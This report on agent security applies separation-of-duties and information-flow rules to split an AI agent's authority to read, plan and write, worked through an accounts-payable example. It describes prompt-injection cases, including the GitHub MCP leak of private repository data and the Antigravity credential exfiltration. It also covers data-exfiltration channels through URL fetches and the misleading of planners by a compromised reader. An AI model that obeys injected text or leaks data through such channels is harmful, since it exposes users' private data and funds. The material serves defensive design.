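# Separation of duties across AI agents: splitting the authority to read, plan and write

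## Separation of duties and agents that both read and act

Separation of duties is the rule that no party may complete a sensitive operation alone. In accounting, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also approve its payment, and the person who deposits cash does not reconcile the bank statements. Security engineers apply a related rule to software, dividing a program so that the part exposed to strangers has few permissions. Designers of AI agents now borrow from both practices.

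An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools to carry out a task over several steps. Many useful agents read untrusted content, meaning text that someone other than the user or operator could have written (an email, a web page, a bug report), and also send messages, edit records or run code. Whoever writes the text can then try to steer the agent's actions. One remedy is to divide the work among a reader that processes untrusted content, a planner that decides the steps, and a writer that changes the outside world. Each has its own authority, which is the data and tools it can use, and something other than the model enforces the limits of that authority. A gate, which is ordinary program code, allows or refuses each proposed action. The aim is containment, which means that an attacker who compromises one agent, and so controls its output, cannot cause harm beyond a limit that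 the designers stated in advance.

### How an agent works

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) divides an agent into a model, a set of tools and a context. The model takes in text and produces text. The tools are software functions that search the web, fetch email or run commands on a computer. The context is a running transcript of the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and all tool calls and results so far.

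The program running the agent sends the whole context to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the context and sends everything to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer. For example, when a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, the model first calls the email tool, and by the second pass the text of every message is in the same context as the user's request.

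A model can affect the world only through the program that runs its tools, and ordinary code in that program can block an action. But the model picks each action based on the entire transcript, and Kim and colleagues stress that any token in it (a word or a fragment of one) can influence the choice.

### Why instructions and data run together

Conventional computers had a version of this problem and largely fixed it by letting the processor mark regions of memory as non-executable, so that bytes that arrive as data do not run as code. Language models have no equivalent mark. All tokens pass through the same attention mechanism, which weighs the parts of the input against one another, and *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) attributes the problem to this uniformity. Developers put labels and delimiters around untrusted text, which helps, but these are also tokens, and *A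 Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) does not count them as a hard security boundary.

The model may build the distinction internally. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) reports a measurement on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open-weight model. It compares the model's internal states for 300 instruction texts and 300 user texts at five depths, using a statistic that grows as two sets of points move apart. The statistic rises from about 0.61 at the input to about 0.91 at layer 8, then falls steadily towards the output, where the next action takes shape. This suggests that the model partly separates the two kinds of text and then partly loses the separation. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model, the states are averages over whole sequences, and the two sets of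 texts may differ in subject and style as well as origin. The distance between averages also does not show which text the model will obey.

Training can help models follow only the intended instruction. *LLMON* (2026) describes a markup language that puts each instruction in a named block and runs only the block named in an explicit call. After fine-tuning on it, models executed the right instruction among several more than 83% of the time, a large gain over the untuned models but still up to about one miss in six. Choosing among competing instructions is also probably an easier test than resisting an attacker who rewrites an email until some version works.

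Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing instructions in content so that a model that reads it will follow them. The harm an attacker can do depends on what the agent can access, and Kim and colleagues observe that current agents by default run as a single party with access to every tool at every step. If an agent on someone's laptop can both read websites and run commands, a stranger who controls one of those websites may be able to delete files on the laptop, which they could not do without the agent.

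Kim and colleagues also describe a subtler attack, data injection, in which the hostile text contains no instruction to the model. For example, a user asks an agent to find the installation guide for a program and follow it, and the agent finds a fake guide and installs the attacker's software. A filter that looks for injected commands would miss this attack, because the user did ask the agent to follow the guide.

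Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, describe the common fault as one of timing. An agent's permissions stay fixed for the session, but its trustworthiness changes with each thing it reads. The same permission to read email lets it summarise meeting notes or extract password-reset links. They also prove that no checker can decide, for every possible agent and input, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. Such a checker would also solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and no algorithm can do that. The proof rules out a general method of prediction, but it matters less for containment, because a gate can refuse a payment without predicting anything.

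### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) documents a single agent that had the authority to read, plan and write. GitHub is a site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. Anyone can file an "issue", typically a bug report, on a public repository. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to outside tools, and GitHub provides an MCP server that lets an agent read and write on a user's behalf.

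The researchers, Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, set up a demo account with one public repository and several private ones. They filed an issue containing injected instructions on the public repository. Then, as the account's owner, they asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent read the issue, fetched material from the private repositories and put it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public one, where anyone could read it. The leak included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

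The software worked as intended, and the user's request was harmless. Heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works on the user's own account. A single grant of access therefore let the agent read text from strangers, read private data and write in public, with no barrier between these abilities. The developer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" in *GitHub MCP Exploited*. Claude Desktop, the application in the demonstration, by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking the calls.

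The researchers demonstrated the attack on their own material, which shows that it is possible but not how often it happens. Invariant Labs also sells security tools for agents, but its proposed fix is easy to assess independently. The fix is a rule in ordinary code that refuses a tool call if an earlier call in the same session named a different repository. This rule would have stopped the leak without having to judge the issue's text. It would also block honest tasks that span two repositories, and it would not protect the one repository the agent is allowed to touch. A newer model might well ignore that particular issue, but the account would still have access to the same repositories.

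### Four rules with similar names

The rules for dividing power have confusingly similar names, and designs for agents mix them freely.

Separation of duties is control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), a catalogue from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation must "identify and document" the "duties of individuals requiring separation", which it chooses itself, and must "define system access authorizations to support separation of duties". According to the catalogue's commentary, the control is meant to reduce "the risk of malevolent activity without collusion". For example, the staff who administer access control should not also administer audits.

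Banks often separate duties with a procedure called maker-checker, in which one person creates a transaction and another must approve it before it takes effect. NIST describes a similar control, dual authorization, which requires two authorized people to approve a privileged command. It suggests rotating the pairs to reduce the risk of collusion.

Least privilege applies to each party separately. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". A system can meet this requirement without separating duties. If a clerk's job is to enter invoices and pay them, least privilege grants the clerk both powers. A system can also separate duties while violating least privilege, as when two administrators approve each other's payments but both have full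 access to the system.

Privilege separation divides a program into parts with different privileges. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applies it to OpenSSH, software for logging in to remote computers. An unprivileged process handles all network traffic. When it needs something privileged, it sends a request to a small privileged process, the monitor, which checks the request against a table of what is allowed at that stage of the login and shuts down if the request is not allowed. The unprivileged process can ask for a digital signature, for example, but never receives the signing key. An attacker who takes over the unprivileged process therefore gains almost no powers. Provos and colleagues report that the split limited the damage from earlier OpenSSH flaws, including some that nobody knew about when they built it.

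(Saltzer and Schroeder also have a principle called *separation of privilege*, which means something else again: a lock that needs two keys. It is nearer to maker-checker than to OpenSSH.)

It is not obvious which of NIST's controls apply to AI agents. AC-5 covers the duties of individuals, so for now it applies to a multi-agent design only by analogy. The least-privilege control, AC-6, explicitly extends to "processes acting on behalf of users", which describes an agent fairly well. NIST is preparing overlays, which are selections of controls adapted to particular kinds of system. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed single-agent and multi-agent systems as proposed use cases. (The title follows an executive order that replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage.) NIST's January outline, *Control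 Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), places the agent volume last in the release order and gives 2027 as the expected completion date for the series.

### Dishonest parties and deceived ones

How well the analogy holds depends on whether the separation is meant to stop a dishonest party from acting alone or a deceived party from doing damage. Saltzer and Schroeder cover both aims when they write that, with two keys in different hands, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to compromise the information. In practice, the two aims call for different arrangements.

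A second signature protects against a dishonest clerk largely because of people's motives. The clerk has to recruit a colleague, who may refuse or report the attempt, and both could lose their jobs. The clerk can hold considerable power as long as it is never enough by itself.

A deceived clerk has recruited nobody and has nothing to hide. The attacker is outside the company, loses little when an attempt fails, and can try again the next day. A second signature helps only if the deception doesn't reach the second clerk. If both clerks rely on the same forged letter, both may sign in good faith, with no collusion for the rule to prevent. It helps to limit what the person who opens the mail can do, and to have whoever acts on the mail check it against something the forger could not write.

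With agents, the problem is mostly deception. A model might also take harmful actions without an outsider's help, and limits on authority are useful there too, but in prompt injection the hostile intent comes from the author of the text. This makes OpenSSH a better precedent than the bank's two signatures. But the OpenSSH monitor accepts only a short list of request types in a fixed format, while an agent that receives a paragraph of prose from a compromised reader can be misled by it, just as the reader was by the email. Splitting one agent into two that exchange prose may only add a step for the attack to pass through.

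### An accounts-payable workflow

In an example constructed to make the damage countable, a company pays 400 suppliers up to €100,000 per payment. Suppliers email invoices, queries and notices of changed bank details. Handling these emails requires five kinds of authority, each of which can be misused in its own way.

| Authority | Ordinary use | Misuse if an attacker controls this authority alone |
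|---|---|---|
| Read supplier email | Extract invoices and requests | Misreport what suppliers wrote |
| Read orders and ledger | Match invoices to orders | Learn prices and amounts due, with no direct way to send them out |
| Change supplier bank details | Keep payment records current | Redirect the next payment that someone else releases |
| Release payments | Pay approved invoices | Pay real suppliers early or twice |
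| Send email | Answer queries | Write to suppliers in the company's name |

If an attacker's email compromises a single agent that holds all five, the agent can replace a supplier's bank details, release a payment to the new account and tell the supplier that the money will be a little late. It can also email the ledger to the attacker, as in the GitHub leak. The €100,000 ceiling applies to each payment, not to the total. One maximum payment for each of 400 suppliers comes to €40 million, and nothing in the set-up so far prevents the agent from repeating this.

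If a separate reader agent receives only the email, the attacker can no longer release a payment directly but still determines what the reader passes on, which could be a false but correctly formatted bank account number. If the writer agent enters the number because the reader supplied it, the attacker has changed the bank details through a reader that had no authority to change them. A company assessing any proposed split should therefore ask what an attacker who compromises the part that reads email can still do. It has to be able to answer with a sum in euros and a list of the records at risk before the email arrives.

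## Deciding which authorities to keep apart

Before a company can estimate the damage from a compromised agent, it needs a list of every tool and data store its agents could access. It decides how to divide that access among agents afterwards. A company that starts with job titles such as "inbox assistant" and "payments assistant" is likely to give each agent whatever access its title suggests, so one agent can end up reading strangers' email and using ledger data to answer it.

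### An inventory of tools and data

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every tool an agent could call and every data store those tools reach.
2. Mark each entry that brings in untrusted content, each that exposes private data and each that writes. One entry can have several marks.
3. Mark each write as reversible, irreversible or visible outside the company.
4. Find the combinations that no single agent may hold.

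For the accounts-payable workflow, the first three steps produce this:

| Tool or store | Untrusted content | Private data | Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier mailbox | Yes | Yes | None |
| Orders and ledger | In free-text fields | Yes | None |
| Change of bank details | No | No | Reversible until the next payment |
| Payment release | No | No | Irreversible in practice |
| Outgoing email | No | No | Irreversible and visible outside |

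The mailbox counts as private as well as untrusted because it holds every other supplier's prices and account numbers. The ledger belongs to the company but can still contain untrusted text, such as an invoice description that a supplier wrote and a clerk pasted in. Trust depends on who could have written the text, wherever it is stored. The bank-details entry shows why step 3 has to consider writes together. A clerk can restore an old account number in a minute, but that doesn't recover a payment already sent to the new one.

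### Reading tools that send data out

A sixth tool that fetches web pages could leak data even if it is described as read-only and changes nothing in the company's systems. Every fetch sends an address to someone else's server, and the server's owner can log it. An injected instruction can therefore tell the agent to fetch a page from the attacker's site with the ledger balance written at the end of the address. The request delivers the data even if the page is blank. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, extends the point to any tool that can load an image or offer the user a link to click. Searching likewise reveals the query to whoever runs the search engine.

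Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's AI programming environment, in which the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type in an online integration guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a browser subagent visit a malicious site. The work was divided between two agents, but the division didn't keep private data away from the outgoing channel.

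Designers can restrict which addresses the agent fetches. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) describes systems that stop an agent from automatically fetching any address that is not already in a public index. This blocks the custom address with the balance written into it, but an attacker who can get their own pages into the index may still have a narrower channel. With 64 such pages, the agent's choice of which one to fetch conveys six bits, since 2⁶ = 64. An eight-digit balance contains about 27 bits, so five fetches are enough. Limiting the agent to a fixed list of sites whose logs no attacker can read would close this channel too, but would cut the agent off from most of the web. Without such a list, the fetch tool belongs in the inventory both as a source of untrusted content and as a write visible outside.

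### Three conventional conflict rules

Companies had to write down forbidden combinations of authority long before they had AI agents. The usual vocabulary comes from role-based access control, in which people get permissions through the roles they hold. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu et al., 2001) defines static separation of duty using a set of roles and a number *n*, where no user may hold *n* or more roles from the set. To prevent one person from both requesting and approving expenditures, the set contains those two roles and *n* is 2. In a set of four roles, *n* = 4 only prevents a user from holding all four, while *n* = 2 prevents a user from holding any two.

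Dynamic separation applies the same count to a session, and history-based separation applies it to a record. Writing *K* for the conflict set, the three rules are:

- Static: $|\text{roles}(u) \cap K| < n$ for every user *u*.
- Dynamic: $|\text{active}(s) \cap K| < n$ for every session *s*, counting the roles in use during that session.
- History-based: $|\text{done}(u, r) \cap K| < n$ for every user *u* and record *r*, counting the steps the user has already taken on that record and the one now requested.

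Static separation is the easiest to audit, because an auditor can check it from the list of assignments. It is also the most rigid. In a small office, the person who enters invoices on Monday may have to approve other people's invoices on Tuesday. Dynamic separation permits that, but it also lets a clerk enter an invoice in the morning, log off, and approve the same invoice in the afternoon, because the clerk never holds both roles at once. History-based separation prevents this by tracking who did what to which invoice. *AuthorityLens* (2026), a study of authority in agent systems, traces this dependence on execution history to work by Sandhu in 1988 and by Simon and Zurko in 1997.

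Dynamic separation is a better defence against a deceived agent than against a dishonest person. A dishonest person is still dishonest in the next session, but an agent that starts a new session with an empty context no longer has the email that deceived it, provided that nothing from the first session survives in a memory file or a record. Static separation can be weaker for agents than for people, because it depends on the system telling the agents apart. If three agents all log in with one employee's account, the access-control system treats them as one user with all their roles. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said at an event reported by MeriTalk (2026), "I would not want to give an agent my privileges or roles."

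A more serious limitation of all three rules is that they check who has which powers but do not track false data as it moves from an email into a record. Suppose an agent reads a forged email and changes a supplier's account number. A second agent, in a new session and under a separate identity, then releases the next payment to the account on file. The money is lost, even though no user, session or record shows a forbidden combination of changing details and paying.

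### Following the information

Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) gives an integrity level to every subject, meaning a user or running program, and to every object, such as a file. A higher level means that the subject or object deserves more trust. Under Biba's strict rule, a subject may read only objects at its own level or above and write only to objects at its own level or below.

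If supplier email has level 0 and the bank-details file has level 1, an agent that reads the email must have a level of 0 or lower, and an agent that writes to the file must have a level of 1 or higher. No agent can meet both conditions, so the work needs at least two agents, one to read and one to write.

Biba also proposed a more flexible version, the low-water-mark rule. A subject may read anything, but its level then falls to that of the lowest thing it has read:

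$$I_{\text{new}}(s) = \min(I(s), I(o))$$

An agent under this rule could correct a bank record before opening the mailbox, but not after. This addresses the timing fault that Shi and colleagues identified, because the agent loses permissions as it becomes less trustworthy. The rule also suits language models unusually well. Conventional programs often keep one input from affecting another, so lowering the whole program's level can be needlessly strict. In an agent, any token in the context can influence the next action, so the only safe estimate of the output's level is the lowest level in the context. The agent can regain a higher level only in a new session without the low-level text.

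Biba's rule, applied strictly, also stops the company from paying anyone. The reader is at level 0, so it can write its summary of an invoice only to a level-0 object. The writer is at level 1 and may not read that object. Under the low-water-mark rule, the writer may read it, but then falls to level 0 and can no longer write to the ledger. Every real invoice starts as untrusted email, so a useful workflow needs a controlled way to raise information to a higher level.

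*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), by David Clark and David Wilson, describes a security model based on how businesses keep books. Users never edit protected records directly. Instead, they run transactions, which are programs that someone has certified to keep valid records valid. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a transaction and the records on which that user may run it, and a person certifies that the list satisfies separation of duties. Whoever certifies a transaction may not run it. A transaction that accepts unverified input must either produce a valid record or reject the input, for every possible value.

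For an invoice, such a transaction might accept an order number and an amount. It looks up the order and refuses unless the supplier has delivered and enough of the order remains unpaid. The email influences which order the company considers, but the evidence that the company owes the money comes from its own records. A change of bank details is much harder to verify. The transaction can check that the new account number has the right number of digits, but the company has no records showing whose account it is. It has to get that evidence from outside the email, for instance by phoning the supplier on the number already on file.

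Clark and Wilson's list can also narrow an agent's authority considerably. An agent with a general bank-transfer tool can pay any sum to any account. An agent limited to commands such as "pay invoice 5512" can choose only the invoice, and code takes the amount and account from the records. The certified transaction has to be ordinary code, because someone must establish how it behaves for every possible input, and nobody can do that for a language model reading arbitrary prose. A model can choose a transaction or fill in its fields, but if it also decides when untrusted information becomes trusted, the certification provides little assurance.

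*L3M* (2026) describes a runtime with a similar division of powers for agents that extend their own software. An agent can grant permissions to the agents it creates but never to itself, and only a human can approve a build recipe. The paper also describes an optional way to divide downloading, building and running software among agents. The downloading agent sees only public lists of software dependencies. The builder and the runner have no network access, and the builder can't run the finished program, though its build steps do run in a sandbox. The runner can't alter the program it receives, because the approval is tied to the program's exact bytes. A compromised builder can still produce a bad program, but it can't send what it finds over the network.

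### The lethal trifecta

Biba's rule protects records from bad information but doesn't keep information secret, so it would have allowed the GitHub leak. After reading the stranger's issue, the agent was at the low level. The rule lets a low-level subject read high-level objects, such as the private repositories, and write to low-level objects, such as the public repository.

Willison's lethal trifecta, which covers this case, is the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Willison argues that the reliable way to prevent such leaks is to remove one of the three, and the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to remove. He dismisses filters that catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

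There is good evidence for that pessimism. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarises a study in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Attack success rates had originally been reported as near zero for most of the defences. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates rose above 90% for most of them, and a contest with 500 human participants defeated them all. The tests date from October 2025 and newer models may resist attacks better, but the protection gained by removing an authority doesn't depend on how well they resist.

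### The Rule of Two

The trifecta concerns theft, and an attacker who redirects a payment need not steal any data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) widens the third property to cover this. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
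- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs [A], [B] and [C] in one session should not run autonomously. It needs human approval or some other reliable check. In the notation above, this rule is dynamic separation with those three as the conflict set and *n* = 3.

The session count needs correcting for agents so that property [A], once on, stays on until the session ends, just as the low-water mark stays down. An agent that gives up its email tool still has the emails in its context, whereas a clerk who gives up a role no longer has it. Meta's example of a safe switch follows this rule. An agent may begin on the open web with no access to internal systems, then make a one-way switch that gives it this access but removes its ability to communicate.

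Meta gives the example of an email assistant that has all three properties, and suggests three ways to fix it. The assistant can read only messages from trusted senders, which removes [A]. It can work in a test environment with no sensitive data, which removes [B]. It can also send only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts [C]. However, a trusted sender can forward a stranger's text. The test environment excludes the user's real inbox, so it is little use to someone who wants their email answered. Meta acknowledges that a person checking drafts may approve them without reading them.

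The name of Meta's rule comes from the Rule of 2 that Chromium's developers added to the browser's documentation in 2019, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*. It tells programmers to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe implementation language and high privilege. A browser team can satisfy the rule by rewriting a component in a safer programming language, but agent designers have no safer kind of model to switch to, so the equivalent of an unsafe language is in effect always present. Read this way, the older rule is stricter than Meta's, because an agent may have untrustworthy inputs or high privilege but never both.

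### Harm from only two properties

Willison welcomed Meta's rule but objected to its diagram, which labelled every overlap of two properties "safe", including untrustworthy inputs with the ability to change state. He argued that an agent with that pair can still do damage even if it never sees private data. He added that an exception for the pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without [B] may write only where nothing important depends on the result, such as in a sandbox cut off from production. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

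The reply works, but most of the difficulty now lies in defining [B]. For example, an agent might be able to read supplier email and change bank details but not see the ledger. A designer who takes [B] to mean only private data would count two properties and approve the agent. On Ayzenberg's reading, the bank-details file is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three. Ayzenberg's reading is the right one, and under it any agent that reads untrusted content and can make a write that matters already breaks the Rule of Two. For agents that change business records, the rule then comes close to Biba's, under which an agent that reads untrusted content should not write to those records.

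The other pairs also carry risks. An agent with [A] and [B] can't act directly, but it can mislead whoever does. If an attacker gets it to report a false account number for a supplier, an employee who trusts the report may enter it. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that the rule doesn't cover, which seems too lenient for a workflow where somebody makes payments based on that response. An agent with [B] and [C] receives no hostile text if its filter works, but it can still make mistakes with real systems. Meta lists agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the risks the rule doesn't address. Two out of three is a minimum standard, and each remaining pair still needs its own review.

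### Official and industry guidance

No official body has published a list of permissions that conflict for companies to adopt. The closest is a June 2026 brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models. The Forum recommends limiting an agent's actions and resources to what is strictly necessary, and placing hard controls outside the model's reasoning, where manipulated text can't override them. It presents a ban on holding all three trifecta properties as one proposed mitigation, which "may be beneficial for use cases deemed higher risk", and leaves deployers to weigh the lost usability. It describes permissions that last for a single task as promising but awkward for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day.

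The Forum considers NIST's SP 800-53 still relevant to the infrastructure around agents, though NIST has not finished the overlays that would adapt it to agents. The Forum also points to the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, from a software security non-profit, as part of the effort to agree on common practice. It cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre on the underlying fault, the lack of a clear boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted data. Controls that accompany the Model Context Protocol let users permit or refuse particular tools, but the Forum, citing the US National Security Agency, cautions that their security depends more on careful implementation than on the protocol.

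According to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), Microsoft's Cloud Adoption Framework recommends using several agents where a workflow crosses a compliance boundary, such as one to prepare financial transactions and another to validate them. This is the maker-checker control used in banks, with agents in both roles. The example doesn't specify whether the validating agent would read the same forged email as the preparing agent. At the event MeriTalk covered, Felipe Fernandez of the security company Fortinet Federal, giving a vendor's opinion rather than government policy, recommended dividing tasks among agents and giving each only the privileges its own actions require.

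### Ten pairs in accounts payable

The company therefore has to draw up its own list. Five authorities make only ten pairs, so it can examine them one by one. For each pair, it helps to imagine an attacker who controls an agent with both authorities. The attacker might be a genuine supplier.

| Pair | What the attacker gains | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read email + read ledger | Can tailor a false report to real orders, or hide ledger data in it | Avoid |
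| Read email + change bank details | An email redirects the next payment | Never |
| Read email + release payments | A supplier's email triggers that supplier's own payment | Never |
| Read email + send email | An email extracts other suppliers' messages | Never |
| Read ledger + change bank details | Can pick the supplier with the most money due | Unnecessary |
| Read ledger + release payments | Can pay real debts early | Allow if no supplier text gets in |
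| Read ledger + send email | Can disclose prices and amounts due | Allow with fixed wording and recipients |
| Change bank details + release payments | Can redirect a payment and complete it | Never |
| Change bank details + send email | Can redirect a payment and reassure the supplier | Never |
| Release payments + send email | Can overpay a supplier and request a "refund" to another account | Never |

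Some of these would be conflicts in any accounts department. Nobody should change an account number and then pay it, even if nothing they read is malicious. Nor should the same person change bank details and send email, because a confirmation sent to the supplier's old address is a good way to discover fraud, and it fails if the person who made the change also writes the confirmation. Office staff read and send email all day, and few auditors would object. But an agent that can do both has the whole trifecta, because the mailbox exposes it to hostile instructions and private data, and sending email lets it pass that data on.

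The six pairs marked "never" are all the possible pairs of four authorities: reading email, changing bank details, releasing payments and sending email. Each of the four conflicts with the other three, so the company needs at least four separate holders. Only the ledger authority can share a holder with another. Any set of three or more authorities includes at least one of these pairs, so the company doesn't need to check larger combinations.

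When two authorities conflict, the company can take one away or require someone else's consent. *AuthorityLens* similarly distinguishes controls that remove a route to an action from controls that keep the route but add a necessary participant. Removal is better when an agent doesn't need the authority, because a second participant can also be deceived. For example, changes to bank details are rare enough that the company can withhold the authority to make them from all agents.

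| Holder | Authority |
|---|---|
| Reader | Read supplier email |
| Planner | Read orders and ledger |
| Payment writer | Release payments for approved invoices |
| Correspondence writer | Send set messages to addresses on file |
| Employee | Change bank details after telephoning the supplier |

That makes five holders. Four would be enough if the planner also released payments, but the table of pairs allows this only if no supplier text reaches the planner, and the planner works from what the reader passes on. Keeping the payment authority separate means that an attacker who influences the planner still has to get past the gate in front of the payment writer.

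Suppose that an email compromises the reader, and that the gate refuses any payment that does not match an open, delivered and unpaid order. The reader can misstate which invoices have arrived, but it can't change an account number or invent a debt, so the worst direct loss is that the company pays some real bills early. If the company owes suppliers €2 million for delivered orders that day, it pays at most that amount early, and only to those suppliers. That would be a cash-flow problem, whereas the single agent's first round of payments put €40 million at risk. The estimate holds only if the reader passes on nothing more than an order number and an amount, because an attacker could use any added explanation to write to the planner.

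## Limiting what the reading agent can pass on

In the accounts-payable design, a compromised reader has no tool for paying anyone or changing a record. It still has to tell the planner what the suppliers wrote, and an attacker's best remaining route to the money is through that report. Programmers faced a similar problem when they began splitting conventional software into parts, and OpenSSH shows how much a narrow connection between the parts can help.

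### The connection inside OpenSSH

Provos and colleagues counted the code on each side of their split. Of about 26,000 lines, including the encryption and compression libraries, 17,589 (68%) run without special privileges and 8,391 (32%) run with them. The monitor has 900 lines. If programming errors occur evenly throughout the code, about two thirds of them no longer give an attacker extra privileges.

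Each request to the monitor starts with a length and an 8-bit number for its type. At the start of a login, the unprivileged process may request only key exchange parameters and a signature. After the key exchange, it may have the monitor check whether a user name is valid. It may submit a password or other proof of identity only after that check.

Besides limiting requests to this short list, the monitor checks what they contain. It compares a password with a database that the unprivileged process can't open. It also stores any challenge it issues and checks the response against it. If an attacker who controls the unprivileged process sends a correctly formatted request to log in as someone else, the monitor still rejects it.

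The programmers made the split by changing about 950 of the 44,000 existing lines and adding about 3,000, and in one test a login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. The overhead was small partly because the monitor never has to interpret prose from strangers. An agent that pays invoices has to act on their contents, so its designers can't expect the overhead to be as small.

### Bernstein's objection

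Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail, a mail server that also runs as several separate processes. In *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2007), he calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argues that removing a program's privileges may reduce the damage from a security hole but rarely closes the hole.

Bernstein's example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined the helper so that it could not read the disk. But the browser relied on the helper's answers, so an attacker who used a bug to take over the helper could still hijack the user's connections by supplying false addresses. He finds the same weakness in qmail. An attacker who took over the part that delivers outgoing mail could not take over the machine, but could read and alter all the outgoing mail. Bernstein concludes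 that qmail stayed secure because it had very few bugs, and that its restricted accounts hadn't helped.

The objection goes too far for OpenSSH, where the split stopped several flaws that would otherwise have given a stranger control of the whole machine. It applies much better to an agent that reads supplier email. Like Netscape's helper, the reader has no dangerous tools, but the planner relies on its answers. The first remedy Bernstein lists, writing code with fewer bugs, isn't available here because nobody knows how to remove a language model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads.

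Bernstein also proposes reducing the amount of code that has to be trusted. This method does apply to agents, and he expects it to take less effort than removing bugs. He calls code untrusted only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements whatever it does. Take a program that extracts the sender's address from an email. If it can read only that one message and print only one line, an attacker who takes it over can make it print a false address, but the attacker could already do that by writing a false address in the message. The protection holds only while the program handles data from a single source. If a program processes the whole mailbox, one message could alter another, so Bernstein recommends processing each source separately and combining the results as late as possible.

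### The Dual LLM pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, strictly separates the work of two language models. A quarantined model, the reader in this report's terms, reads untrusted content and has no tools. A privileged model acts as both planner and writer. It has the tools and never sees untrusted content. Ordinary code, which Willison calls the controller, passes data between the two models.

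If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

1. The controller passes the user's request to the planner.
2. The planner asks the controller to fetch the latest email and store it under the name VAR1.
3. The controller does so but shows the planner only the name.
4. The planner asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the reader's prompt and stores the answer as VAR2.
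5. The planner tells the controller to display "Your latest email, summarized:" followed by VAR2, and the controller fills in the text on the user's screen.

The planner handles both texts as named references that it cannot open, so an instruction hidden in the email never enters its context. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, similarly finds that an injection cannot add a tool call. It can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses that answer.

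A wrong answer from the reading agent can be enough for an attack to succeed. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe a planner that has a reader find an email address in untrusted text and store it in a variable. The planner then sends a message to that address without seeing it, so if the reader supplies the attacker's address, the message goes to the attacker. They also point out that a reader drafting a reply can hide in it any private data it was given, or a new injection aimed at the recipient. Willison adds that the reader's summary can include text meant to manipulate the user, such as a promise of a funny picture to anyone who pastes a block of encoded text into a certain website.

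Willison himself calls the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner defeats the protection. Two years later, he credited CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, with addressing a flaw in the pattern.

### One reader for each document

A reader that processes the whole inbox in one session mixes the sources that Bernstein wanted to keep apart, and one hostile email can change what it reports about all the others. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a variant of the Dual LLM pattern that avoids this, named after map-reduce, a method of dividing a large computation into independent pieces and combining the results. A separate model without tools reads each document. Ordinary code can then combine the answers in a way that limits the effect of one false answer. A model with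 tools can also combine them, if code first checks that every answer has a safe form, such as a number.

In one example, an agent looks through a user's files for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports only whether it contains an invoice. Instructions hidden in a file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, but they can't make the agent send a different one. This protection weakens if the model that writes the email also reads the selected files, because all of them can then influence its output at once. The model should attach the files by reference without reading them, using numbers rather than file names if strangers can choose the names.

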